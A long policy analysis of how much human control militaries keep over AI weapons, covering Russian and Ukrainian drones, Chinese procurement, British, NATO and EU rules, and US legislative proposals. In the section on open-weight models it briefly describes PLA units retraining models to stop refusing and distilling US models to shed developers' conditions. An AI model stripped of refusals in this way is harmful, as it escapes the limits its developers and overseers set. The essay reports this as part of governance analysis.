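The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* summarises a New York Times investigation. Operators sent the drone to a petrol station, where it picked its exact target using software trained to recognise propane tanks. It then failed to get round a building and exploded. Researchers who examined an onboard computer found unencrypted images of the terrain and code listing the types of object the system would attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs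 that the computer was its Jetson Orin, a civilian module that costs a few hundred dollars.

The code is the strongest public evidence of Russian autonomous targeting so far, but Ukrainian officials and specialists supplied much of it, and they have an interest in showing that Russian weapons are dangerous. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* had earlier noted that nobody else had confirmed Ukraine's description of the V2U. Humans decided to attack a petrol station in a city, so a rule requiring a person to pick the exact tank might have made no difference to the people nearby.

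Russian policy reveals little about human control. The State Armament Programme, which sets the military's ten-year priorities, is classified. In June 2025 President Vladimir Putin ordered the next one to focus on integrating advanced technology, particularly AI. A draft law published in March 2026 would introduce risk rules and certification for AI but exempt defence and security. Russia has also opposed new binding rules at the talks in Geneva. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a commander must approve a search area, how often the V2U attacks the wrong object, or who decided to remove the modem.

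### How the human role narrows

Suppose a unit attacks supply lorries on a road behind enemy lines, using drones that fly at 100 km/h. Over two years it adopts a series of improvements. Armies already use some of them, and developers are working on the rest.

| Version of the software | What a person still chooses | Time from that choice to impact |
|---|---|---|
| None: the pilot steers to the end | The lorry and the moment of impact | Almost none |
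| Steers the last 500 metres | The lorry | 18 seconds |
| Marks vehicles and locks on from 2 km | Whether to accept the marked vehicle | 72 seconds |
| Also finds the vehicle again after losing sight of it | The first vehicle | 72 seconds or more |
| Searches a stretch of road 10 km away | The road and the type of vehicle | At least 6 minutes |

The unit has a good reason for each change. It adopts the second version because of jamming, and the third because stronger jammers reach further and the software can spot vehicles that a tired pilot misses. One user quoted in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (Кузаков and Мартищенко, 2026) says that you may not even see a target that the AI has already marked from a kilometre away. A pilot who approves such a target without seeing it is relying on the software to have identified it correctly.

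The fourth version lets a drone find its target again after losing sight of it, so that an attack isn't wasted whenever a lorry passes under trees. Although this looks like a minor fix, if two similar lorries drive under the trees, the software may follow the wrong one when they come out. An engineer, probably trying to improve the hit rate, chose how similar a vehicle must be to the original target for the drone to follow it, and that setting now sometimes determines who dies.

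By the fifth version, the drone is an autonomous weapon under the definition used by the Red Cross and the Pentagon, and the Pentagon's directive would require senior officials to review it. The Ukrainian ministry, which has no definition of its own, might still be applying the same sentence about human verification. Its officers could have taken verification to mean watching the target until impact, then locking on, then accepting a marked box, and finally approving a road. Each change was an update that a manufacturer wrote and a unit bought, so nobody had to sign an order removing the human.

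Training can make the change harder to reverse. CSIS found that soldiers can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. That greatly helps an army short of people, but operators who have never flown manually will be less able to take over when the software goes wrong. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that human control is already an illusion because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the machine. His claim is too strong for the Bumblebee attack, where two people checked a building against a map, but it fits the later versions in the table.

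The process does not have to be gradual. People chose to build the later V2Us without a modem and to launch the ten quadcopters near Bakhmut, so a clear rule could have applied to both decisions. A ministry could stop the unit in the example at the third version by requiring a drone to abandon its attack when it loses its target. This would mean fewer hits, and the ministry would have to define "losing" a target precisely enough for engineers to test.

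### Survival and the export of wartime weapons

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs the company that makes the TFL-1, argues for fewer limits. He told NPR that if Russia lets AI make decisions when it attacks and Ukraine refuses to do so when it defends itself, then Ukraine loses, and "there's no way for us to argue about the ethics of AI." He profits from selling these drones, but he also lives in a country under invasion, and a limit that causes Ukraine to lose territory leaves more people under Russian occupation.

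His point about speed is most convincing for interceptors, the drones Ukraine uses to shoot down other drones. They have seconds to react, and their targets usually have nobody aboard. The argument is much weaker for attacks on a lorry or a building, where an operator can often spend a minute looking. Terminal guidance already defeats much of the jamming while leaving the choice of target to a person, so the need to survive justifies terminal guidance more easily than it justifies letting a drone search alone. Ukraine also fights largely on its own territory, so many of the civilians a drone searching alone might kill are Ukrainian.

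Azhnyuk's argument applies to a country fighting for its existence. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will eliminate human targeting. Weapons developed under those incentives could then be sold to countries that face no such emergency.

Ukraine has already begun to make such sales easier. By 8 July 2026 it had signed a "Drone Deal", an agreement on joint production, supply or technology exchange, with Denmark, the Netherlands, the three Baltic states, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. About 20 more states were negotiating, according to Sayenko Kharenko's *Ukraine introduces a special mechanism for arms exports* (2026). The export control service must decide on a transfer within 30 days. If the defence ministry or an intelligence agency misses its deadline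 for comment, the transfer counts as approved, according to Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine introduces a controlled arms export framework* (2026). Delay by these agencies therefore leads to approval instead of holding it up, whereas at home Ukraine had only shortened delays.

The ministry still keeps a list of critical goods that companies may not export, and Chambers' *New procedure for the export of weapons and defence technologies* says applicants must document the grounds for the transfer and the foreign buyer's eligibility. But Ukraine's rule on verifying targets applies to its own forces, so a foreign army could use the same drone under looser rules unless the contract or the software prevented it. A technical restriction is possible in principle, since the VGI-9 module already requires a PIN before its targeting function will work.

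Foreign buyers can also set their own limits. Some, such as Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, have good reason to want these weapons quickly because they border Russia or its ally Belarus. But buyers risk treating success in Ukraine as a substitute for testing. A model trained on Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields may perform quite differently in a Gulf city full of pickup trucks, and the buyer's own weapons review would need evidence from that setting.

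Even strict export rules would not contain the technology. Bondar found that American companies made more than half of the 705 AI-related components identified in Russian drones, most of them ordinary commercial electronics. Nvidia denies selling its Jetson Orin modules in Russia and says it cannot trace those that resellers pass on. Anthropic could refuse to sign a contract with the Pentagon, but a company that sells small computers to students and hobbyists never learns which computers will end up in weapons.

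## China's military purchases and its stated limits

Outsiders judge what limits the People's Liberation Army (PLA) puts on its AI mainly from the notices it posts online to find suppliers, public statements by Chinese diplomats, and articles in Chinese military newspapers. Investigators learned much of what they know about Russian drones from wreckage, but China has not fought a full-scale war since 1979, so there is no Chinese wreckage to examine.

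### What procurement notices reveal

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has done most of the systematic work on China's military AI purchases. For *Harnessed Lightning*, CSET researchers picked out 343 AI equipment contracts from about 66,000 records that the army and state-owned defence companies published between April and November 2020. They sorted the contracts by hand into seven kinds of application. Another CSET study compared Chinese and American purchases from the same months under seven headings, including autonomous vehicles, electronic warfare, command and control, and target recognition. All the headings describe functions rather than limits on use.

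Later studies drew on more documents. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts awarded to 1,560 organisations in 2023 and 2024. They looked more closely at the 338 organisations with at least two contracts. Nearly three-quarters of these were companies that reported no state ownership, but state-owned groups and defence-linked institutes held eleven of the top fifteen places.

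The contracts were small, averaging about $256,000 across the 2,090 notices that gave a price, which totaled $535.5 million. Purchases seem to be growing, since the PLA published 1,249 award notices between May and December 2024, about 20% more than in the same months of 2023.

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied an earlier stage of the purchase, when a unit tells companies what it wants. They used keywords and a language model to find more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, and read a large subset themselves. Some were very specific. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted software to recognise submarines from sonar data, find camouflaged soldiers or assess bomb damage from the air. Many suppliers had only three to six months to deliver, which suggests the army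 was trying out prototypes.

The notices include no classified purchases, and CSET found no requests for major weapons among them. The notices also don't show whether a product worked or entered service. They are no longer online, and CSET does not cite individual ones, so other researchers cannot easily check its interpretation.

The biggest gap concerns rules of use. Probasco and colleagues describe no clause that forbids a use or names the officer who must approve a target. That is weak evidence that such rules don't exist, because an army would normally put them in its own regulations rather than in purchase requests. Similarly, someone who read only American requests for image-recognition software might never learn about Directive 3000.09.

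Some requests set technical limits. Buyers of surveillance cameras, for example, asked for an "erroneous capture rate" below one in 10 million, a limit that mostly protects the army's own bases. Probasco and colleagues report no equivalent limit on how often targeting software may mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one.

### The 2021 position paper and the definition of a banned weapon

In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on military AI to the United Nations talks on conventional weapons in Geneva. The paper called on states, and major powers in particular, to develop military AI prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage. It also said that weapons should comply with the law of war and that humans should keep control of them and bear responsibility for their use. These principles resemble the ones the Pentagon adopted in 2020 and are just as hard to apply to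 a particular purchase, because the paper sets no error rates or tests and does not say who must approve a weapon.

China aimed the line about absolute advantage largely at the United States. In its 2019 defence white paper, it accused the United States of using technological and institutional innovation to pursue "absolute military superiority". China therefore presents its programme as a response to American actions, much as Hegseth cites rivalry to justify moving faster.

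China has also said that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. The scope of such a ban would depend on how these weapons are defined. In a 2018 working paper for the same talks, China listed five basic characteristics of these weapons, and the most natural reading is that a weapon must have all five to qualify. The table applies these characteristics to the ten quadcopters in the reported test near Bakhmut and the Russian V2U drones recovered without a modem, both from the war in Ukraine.

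| Characteristic | Bakhmut quadcopters | V2U without a modem |
|---|---|---|
| It is lethal | Yes | Yes |
| No human intervenes or has control during the whole task | Yes, after launch | Yes, after launch |
| Nobody can stop it once it has started | Probably | Probably |
| It kills regardless of conditions and targets | Arguably, since it attacked everything it saw | Probably not, if it looks for listed types of object |
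| It learns by itself and expands its functions beyond human expectations | No sign of this | No sign of this |

Neither weapon meets all five conditions, so a ban based on them would probably allow both. Under the Red Cross's broader definition, the quadcopters would count as autonomous weapons, and so would the V2U if Ukraine's account of it is right.

China's ban would also restrict armies very little. The law of war already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and few commanders would want a weapon that nobody can stop and that develops in ways its makers did not expect. A ban that leaves out the autonomous weapons armies want would not change what they buy, even if states are more likely to agree on a narrow ban than a broad one.

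A second Chinese paper, from 2022, sets a stricter standard. It divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which have the five characteristics, and acceptable ones, which may be highly autonomous but must stay under human control so that people can suspend them at any time. A drone that has lost its radio link fits neither category. If the PLA applied the requirement for human control, it would have to make such a drone abandon its attack. There is no public evidence on whether it does.

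### Why the Communist Party might limit autonomy

The PLA is the armed force of the Chinese Communist Party, and political officers share command of its units with military officers. The Party therefore has its own reason to distrust a weapon that acts without orders, because the threat of dismissal can deter a general from disobeying but has no effect on software.

The PLA Daily, the army's official newspaper, regularly insists on human command. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles that the newspaper published between January 2018 and June 2026. The number of articles that gave a human commander final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The newspaper usually argues that only a person can bear the risks and responsibility of war.

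Much of the increase came from the newspaper writing more about AI. Its AI-related articles rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, while the share containing this claim rose from about 4.7% to 6.1%. Lim's keyword method counts phrases and does not interpret each article closely. Since the newspaper belongs to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, its articles are evidence of the official line and not of what officers believe or do.

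The Party's distrust of its own officers could have the opposite effect. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of two members of the commission, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. That left only one of the six members President Xi Jinping had appointed in 2022, and he had never commanded troops in the field. Lim argues that Xi hopes AI will make up for commanders he doesn't trust. Probasco and colleagues likewise think the PLA wants decision-support systems partly because it doubts its officers' judgment.

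These two motives are compatible if headquarters uses AI to take decisions away from officers in the field. Humans would still be in control, but they would be fewer and further from the fighting. This kind of limit protects the Party's authority and benefits civilians only incidentally. Senior officers in Beijing could approve a long list of software-generated targets without checking any of them, and the Party would still have full control.

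Even a commander with the final say may have little to decide. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same. Reuters could not verify this, according to the Taipei Times (2025). A commander who spent one minute on each scenario would need about 167 hours to read them all, so in practice he would see only a few, chosen by the software.

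Chinese specialists also have doubts about the technology. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviewed 59 journal articles that Chinese officers, defence engineers and academics published between 2020 and 2022. The writers saw AI as a chance to catch up with or overtake the US military, but they described serious obstacles to developing and fielding it, and many feared that the PLA was still behind. Unreliable data may be one obstacle, since Lim also tracked concerns about fabricated data in PLA Daily articles. A model trained on falsified exercise results would give commanders bad advice.

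### Buying open-weight models

The Pentagon had to negotiate with Anthropic when it wanted to remove the company's restrictions on Claude. The PLA can often avoid such negotiations because leading Chinese developers publish open-weight models. A unit can copy one to a closed network and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The developer cannot see what the unit asks the model and has no account to suspend.

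PLA units request these models by name. Reuters found a dozen tenders in 2025 that named DeepSeek and one that named Alibaba's Qwen, according to BusinessWorld, though it could not verify all of them. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for DeepSeek-based tools. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe several in more detail:

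- In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber training range that used DeepSeek for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".
- In August 2025 another unit wanted DeepSeek for translation, flight path analysis and comparing images.
- Other requests wanted it to command a group of unmanned vehicles and to support "psychological attack".

The two researchers chose these examples to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, so the sample isn't representative. The examples do show that some units wanted commercial models for offensive work as well as paperwork.

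The choice of models has since widened. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), which covers a November report by two US House committees, describes a May 2026 request that named DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax. All of them had to run on an internal military network without internet access. This limit protects military secrets but doesn't restrict what the models may do. It also means the army must find and fix the models' faults itself.

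A developer can still attach conditions to an open-weight model through its licence. DeepSeek's earlier licence prohibited military use, but in January 2025 the company released its R1 model under the MIT licence, an open-source licence that does not restrict use. Even a strict licence is hard to enforce against an army whose networks are secret. Recorded Future (2025), a US security company, judges that the PLA very likely uses Meta's models for intelligence work, although Meta's terms for its Llama models restrict military use.

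Closed models offer only partial protection. Chinese military researchers have trained their own systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents. This technique, called distillation, can transfer some of a model's abilities without the conditions its developer attached. A developer can close the accounts it catches doing this, but it cannot recover the outputs already collected.

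A Chinese company that objected to military use would also have little legal protection, since the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. The House committees reported that people linked to a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited the developer Zhipu several times, but the committees did not know what the visitors discussed there. No Chinese developer is publicly known to have refused a military contract. A refusal would probably achieve less than Anthropic's did, because of the law and because the military can use open-weight models without a contract.

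### Whether China accepts fewer limits

Many people in Washington claim that China accepts fewer limits on military AI than the United States does. The best evidence for this concerns surveillance and propaganda. Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet and for a tool to screen the online activity of thousands of people. The requests often don't specify who would be monitored, so some of the targets may be soldiers. But the request for deepfake systems suggests that the PLA does not rule out using AI to manipulate people inside China.

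The evidence on weapons is thinner. Two dozen of the tenders and patents Reuters examined were for drones that could recognise and track targets and fly in formation with little human intervention. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes an essay in which the CSET researchers report plans for swarms that identify and attack targets. Tenders and patents are evidence only of ambitions, and the Pentagon has similar ones. IBTimes UK noted that the US military planned to field thousands of autonomous drones by the end of 2025, while Chinese defence chiefs stressed human oversight.

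China also has fewer outside checks. It has published no counterpart to the US Directive 3000.09 naming the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon. In the United States, Anthropic could challenge the defence secretary in court, and journalists could sue to see contracts. Chinese courts and newspapers answer to the Party, so China can more easily drop a limit without the public noticing.

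Some of the evidence suggests restraint. China, unlike the United States, is a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 obliges it to review new weapons. Most of the targeting requests that Probasco and colleagues found were for finding, locating and tracking targets, steps that come before the decision to strike. The PLA often gives suppliers only three to six months to build a prototype, but these deadlines do not show that China is more reckless than the United States, because the Pentagon wants to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release.

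Race models give some support to Washington's suspicion, since they predict that a buyer that is behind but still competitive will cut the most corners. Many of the Chinese specialists whose articles CSET reviewed thought the PLA was in that position. But a party that also fears losing control of its army has a reason for caution that the models leave out.

China appears to accept fewer ethical limits than the United States on monitoring and manipulating people, and outsiders have fewer ways to check on its army. The public record does not support the broader claim common in Washington, because nobody has shown that Chinese weapons operate with less human control than American ones. To show that, researchers would need the PLA's rules of engagement, its test results or a record of which prototypes it adopted.

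They would also need to know what a Chinese drone does when it loses its link. In a war over Taiwan, both sides would probably jam each other's signals heavily. Central control works only while messages get through, so the PLA would have to choose between drones that abandon the mission, which suits the Party's interest in control, and drones that carry on alone, which suits the wish to win. The PLA may already have made this choice in its software, but it has not published it.

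## Britain, NATO and the European Union

European buyers publish much more about how they approve military AI than China does. NATO adopted its AI principles in October 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Britain published its own in June 2022, four months after the invasion. Both have rearmed since. If the race models are right, NATO and Britain should by now be dropping the limits that slow them down.

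### Britain's principles and the directive on dependable AI

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) sets out five principles that resemble the Pentagon's. Staff must assess how a system affects people, establish which humans are responsible for it, make sure the relevant people understand it, reduce unintended bias and harm, and show that it is reliable, robust and secure.

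An annex deals with weapons. According to *New UK government position on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Article 36, the government accepted that it would be unacceptable for a weapon to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The government did not specify how much involvement is appropriate in each context.

In November 2024 the ministry turned the principles into compulsory steps in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). Every project team must assess ethical risk at the outset, and again whenever a material change alters the risk. The team combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, and the resulting rating determines who must approve the project:

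| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A body for the whole ministry, such as its investment approvals committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

Each organisation also appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who ensures that risks are assessed but does not certify individual systems. When a project moves from developers to a fighting unit, the senior officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the remaining risk. Executive boards report to the second permanent secretary every year.

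JSP 936 contains no list of banned systems. The ministry argues that compliance depends on how a system performs a task, not on which task it performs, and expects that designers can make most ideas acceptable. The directive therefore mainly sets safety limits and procedures, and rules out few uses in advance. A team that cannot meet a requirement may "tailor" it, provided the team assesses and manages the extra risk. This resembles a waiver, except that the tailoring rule doesn't name an official who must sign off on the change.

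### A recognition tool goes through the process

Suppose the Army wants software that spots military vehicles in video from a surveillance drone and passes their positions to the artillery. JSP 936 covers object recognition for surveillance, so the team must take legal advice and identify everyone the software could affect, including civilians near a target. It must also define the operating conditions, such as daylight, open country and one type of camera, and set performance targets for those conditions.

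The risk assessment starts with a quick triage, according to the *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024). *The UK's AI Principles*, part of a set of discussion cards, then prompts project teams to consider how the system might fail, who would suffer, how someone might misuse it and what would happen if nobody used it.

The team fears that the software will mistake a farm lorry for an army one, and rates that risk severe. But approval depends on the residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. The team adds an analyst to check every detection, and the rating falls to moderate. This moves the decision from the second permanent secretary to the Army.

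This is the weakest point in the procedure, because a promised safeguard lowers the risk rating and with it the rank of the person who decides. If the analyst later gets 20 seconds per vehicle, as an Israeli officer described, the rating depends on a check that barely happens. The team would have to reassess the risk after a material change, but someone must first recognise that shorter reviews count as a material change. The ministry's AI policy unit is also supposed to give "special attention" to AI that contributes to strikes. The team must refer a system to the unit when its ethical risk warrants top-level ownership, so a system rated as moderate risk may not be referred.

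Engineers keep separate data for training, testing and verification, and a different team does the verification. If the Army wants to use the tool in a city, the team has to assess it again. If the software behaves outside acceptable bounds, the unit must stop using it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

An outsider could follow most of these steps but not the scoring. *Supporting Resources*, from the same set of cards, says the risk assessment toolkit in Part 2 of JSP 936 is not currently available to the public.

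### Whether the British rules held

In October 2025 the ministry published *Laying the Groundwork*, a stocktake based on statements from its component organisations. The ministry said its progress on responsible AI was at a "formative stage". Every statement mentioned the shortage of qualified staff, which was the biggest problem overall. Organisations also said they urgently needed more consistent contract terms, and some could not yet judge suppliers' claims well.

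These admissions are more credible than the praise in the same report, since the ministry was assessing its own work. It did not say how many systems its teams had rated critical, how many had gone to ministers or how many had been stopped, so readers cannot tell whether the process ever blocked a purchase.

Meanwhile, the pressure for speed has grown. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity*, a critical commentary, reports that the 2025 Strategic Defence Review called for armed forces "ten times more lethal" and £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" connecting weapons systems. The review also predicted that Britain's competitors would ignore common ethical standards, according to a passage quoted by an MP in the Commons and reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Autonomous weapons systems*.

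In February 2026 the ministry began a *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026), seeking a regulatory environment "as permissive and simple as possible". The trade association techUK told members in *Call for evidence* (2026) that the review covered safety-related and operational rules for everything from development and testing to deployment. The ministry stated its preference for permissive rules before it had collected the evidence, although some of the rules may well be duplicates, since civilian and military regulation overlap.

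In May, the armed forces minister, Al Carns, said that Britain must be able to remove the human from targeting when necessary, because its adversaries would not accept the same constraints. He saw no conflict with official policy, according to In.gr (2026), a Greek news site that reported on his interview with the Financial Times. Yet Britain had recently told a UN body that it had no autonomous weapons operating outside human supervision and no plans to develop any, according to Info7's *Evalúa Reino Unido usar armas sin intervención humana*.

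Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) described the discussion as being about lifting a requirement that humans always choose targets. Neither the 2022 policy nor the Pentagon's directive is that strict, and a minister could argue that setting a missile's search area is enough human involvement when the missile is searching for warships at sea. Carns pointed out that some British missiles already find and hit targets with little human help. So he may be right that his position fits the policy.

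MiGFlug's *The UK’s Drones Won’t Always Ask Permission to Fire* claims that under the government's 2026 investment plan, at least some weapons will choose targets without a human authorising each strike. MiGFlug is a commercial aviation site and a weak source for this claim. The article also describes Project NYX, which is to provide up to 24 armed drones by 2030 to fly with the Army's Apache helicopters.

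Late in 2026 another minister, Luke Pollard, repeated Britain's earlier position while explaining why the country had joined a UN consensus on preparing a new instrument. UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development* reports him saying that humans must remain responsible for decisions on force and that weapons which select and engage targets need context-appropriate human involvement.

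The British wording has therefore stayed the same, while ministers have shown more interest in using the latitude it allows. The timing only partly fits the race models. Britain issued its most detailed rules almost three years into the war in Ukraine, when the threat had already risen. But Britain was not fighting in that war, and the cover note described the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state", so teams could start work before they fully complied.

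### NATO's principles and the purchase of Maven

NATO has six principles for AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. As quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website, they call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Members apply the principles through their own national procedures, but NATO has to apply them itself to the systems it buys for its shared headquarters.

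NATO's most important AI purchase so far is Maven Smart System NATO, from the American software company Palantir. The system combines data from many sources for commanders and supports intelligence work and planning. NATO's Joint Warfare Centre (2025) calls it the alliance's first AI-enabled system for command and control in war.

NATO's technology agency closed the deal for Palantir's Maven AI system on 25 March 2025 (NCIA, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, 2025). NATO had outlined the requirement only six months earlier, and it called the purchase one of the fastest in its history (statement quoted in DefenseScoop, *NATO inks deal with Palantir for Maven AI system*). When it announced the contract in April, it planned to deploy the system within 30 days and did not disclose the price (Resilience Media, *NATO Deploys Palantir’s AI Warfighting Platform Amid Renewed Push for Interoperability*).

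An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025) said that defence software normally takes years to buy, certify and deploy, and is typically out of date by then. NATO's six-month purchase avoided that problem. NATO could move quickly partly because it held no competition. Rozouvan reports in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that the allies agreed to buy from a single source and that nine member states were already using the software.

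Use in nine countries is decent evidence that the software works, but weaker evidence that it meets NATO's principles. Without rival bidders, NATO could not give points for explainability or robustness. NATO does not appear to have published the requirement, so outsiders cannot tell whether Palantir had to pass a test based on any of the six principles. JSP 936 described a NATO board's certification standard for responsible AI as still in development in November 2024, about two months into the purchase, so Palantir probably had no finished standard to meet.

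NATO had reasons to hurry besides fear of Russia. OODA Loop's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir*, summarising the Financial Times, mentions competition with China and European anxiety that the United States might withdraw its protection. If that anxiety played a part, Palantir was an odd choice, because the purchase tied NATO's headquarters more closely to an American company.

### The military exclusion in the EU's AI Act

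The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most extensive AI law in force in Europe, but Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of who sells or uses them. The exclusion therefore covers a private company building a targeting tool for an army as well as the army itself. The law's recitals justify this on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is a better framework for regulating lethal force.

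The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. Suppose the maker of the vehicle-recognition tool sells it to both the French army and a police force that wants to track cars.

- If the company makes a version only for the army, the Act does not apply to that version.
- If it sells one product to both, it must make the product comply with the Act, including any duties for high-risk uses. The army can still use it for military purposes without following the Act.
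- If the army later lends its military version to the police, that use falls under the Act, and whoever uses it that way has to ensure that it complies.

An army that buys a commercial product may therefore get documentation and risk controls that civilian law required. This benefit is incidental, and the army loses it if it orders a special version. Likewise, a developer that sells a general-purpose language model to the public keeps its duties under the Act for that model, even if a defence ministry also buys it.

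The EU limits autonomous weapons through its funding rules. The 2021 regulation on the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint research and development, bars grants for lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over decisions to select and strike human targets. This ethical limit is published and binding, but it covers only projects that seek EU money. A government can develop the same weapon from its own budget.

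### France and Germany

France rejects fully autonomous lethal weapons but wants partially autonomous ones. In a 2021 opinion, the Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the French defence minister, based the distinction on the chain of command. A fully autonomous weapon could change the rules or purpose of its mission without human approval. Commanders can delegate tasks such as identifying and engaging targets to a partially autonomous weapon, but only within a framework they have set.

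France could class the drone from the Ukrainian example, which searches a stretch of road for a given type of vehicle, as partially autonomous because a commander has chosen the road and the vehicle type. The Red Cross would call it an autonomous weapon. France's promise, like China's proposed ban, does not cover the weapons that armies want most. But the French definition at least depends on orders and responsibility, which a military lawyer can check.

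France has also tried to avoid depending on foreign models. In January 2026 its defence ministry announced a framework agreement with the French company Mistral AI, which gives the armed forces access to Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. Using a national supplier makes it harder for a foreign government to cut off access, but it doesn't add limits on how the models are used. Mistral may find it harder than Anthropic did to refuse a government, since the French government is its most important political supporter.

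Germany's 2018 and 2021 coalition agreements rejected lethal autonomous weapons outside human control, a commitment that is politically but not legally binding. Germany has since turned to domestic start-ups for attack drones. One of them, Helsing, makes the HX-2, which uses AI to keep finding its target despite jamming. Helsing says that a human stays "in or on the loop" for critical decisions. A person "on the loop" supervises the drone and can intervene, but only while the link to it works, so the German army would still have to specify what the drone does when it loses that link.

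### What comes with an American model

On 24 August 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, made Britain the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. A month later he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. In *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) expect Britain to keep relying on American technology and describe worries in Westminster that Washington or a supplier could use a "kill switch" to turn a system off. They want mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI.

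MPs share the worry about supply. In July the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned in *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities* that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technology, and cited recent American restrictions on some AI models. Tinline (2026) thinks Britain can develop its own AI without giving up the alliance, in *UK’s armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*.

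Both warnings concern losing access, but a foreign model can also have the wrong limits for its buyer. Suppose a British headquarters uses a planning tool that contains an American language model. The developer has adjusted the model's refusals to suit the Pentagon, which insists that the model be available for any lawful use, and "lawful" in that contract means lawful under American law. Britain joined Additional Protocol I and the United States never did, so a use can be lawful for the United States but not for Britain. The model may therefore help with requests that British lawyers would reject.

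JSP 936 covers part of this problem. Before British forces use foreign AI, the senior officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy, and somebody must supply a statement of ethics assurance. That requires information about training and tests, which a supplier can withhold as a trade secret. If it does, the directive calls for "alternative strategies" to reach a sufficient understanding. The most obvious is to test the model independently, but the ministry's own stocktake shows that it lacks the people to do much testing.

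A dependent buyer can add limits more easily than it can remove them. Britain can forbid its officers to use a permissive model for certain tasks, put its own filters in front of it or require an analyst's approval. But it cannot make an American company remove a model's refusals, supply the next version or keep a service running against the US government's orders. NATO may not even be a party to the contracts that limit the language models inside Maven.

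## Limits proposed by legislatures and oversight bodies

In 2026 members of the US Congress tried to turn some of the Pentagon's own rules on AI into law. They mainly used the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets military policy and spending ceilings. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than six decades, so members attach proposals to it that would probably fail on their own.

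### The Senate committee's version

The Senate's armed services committee finished its version of the fiscal year 2027 defense bill on 10 June 2026, five days after President Trump ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require systems to let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

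The first phrase comes from the directive. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) traces the second to an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat and former Navy combat pilot. Much of the rest follows a bill by two other Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

Both phrases are vague, but the bill adds some detail. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it. The system must have a fail-safe that allows manual control, give its controllers adequate monitoring data, and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

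A stand-alone Senate bill, S. 4682, published on GovInfo, has a similar list but applies it only "to the maximum extent practicable", and parts of it only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could argue that manual control is impracticable for a drone built to keep flying after jamming has cut its link. If the final law has the same qualifiers, it might barely affect the weapons that worry people most.

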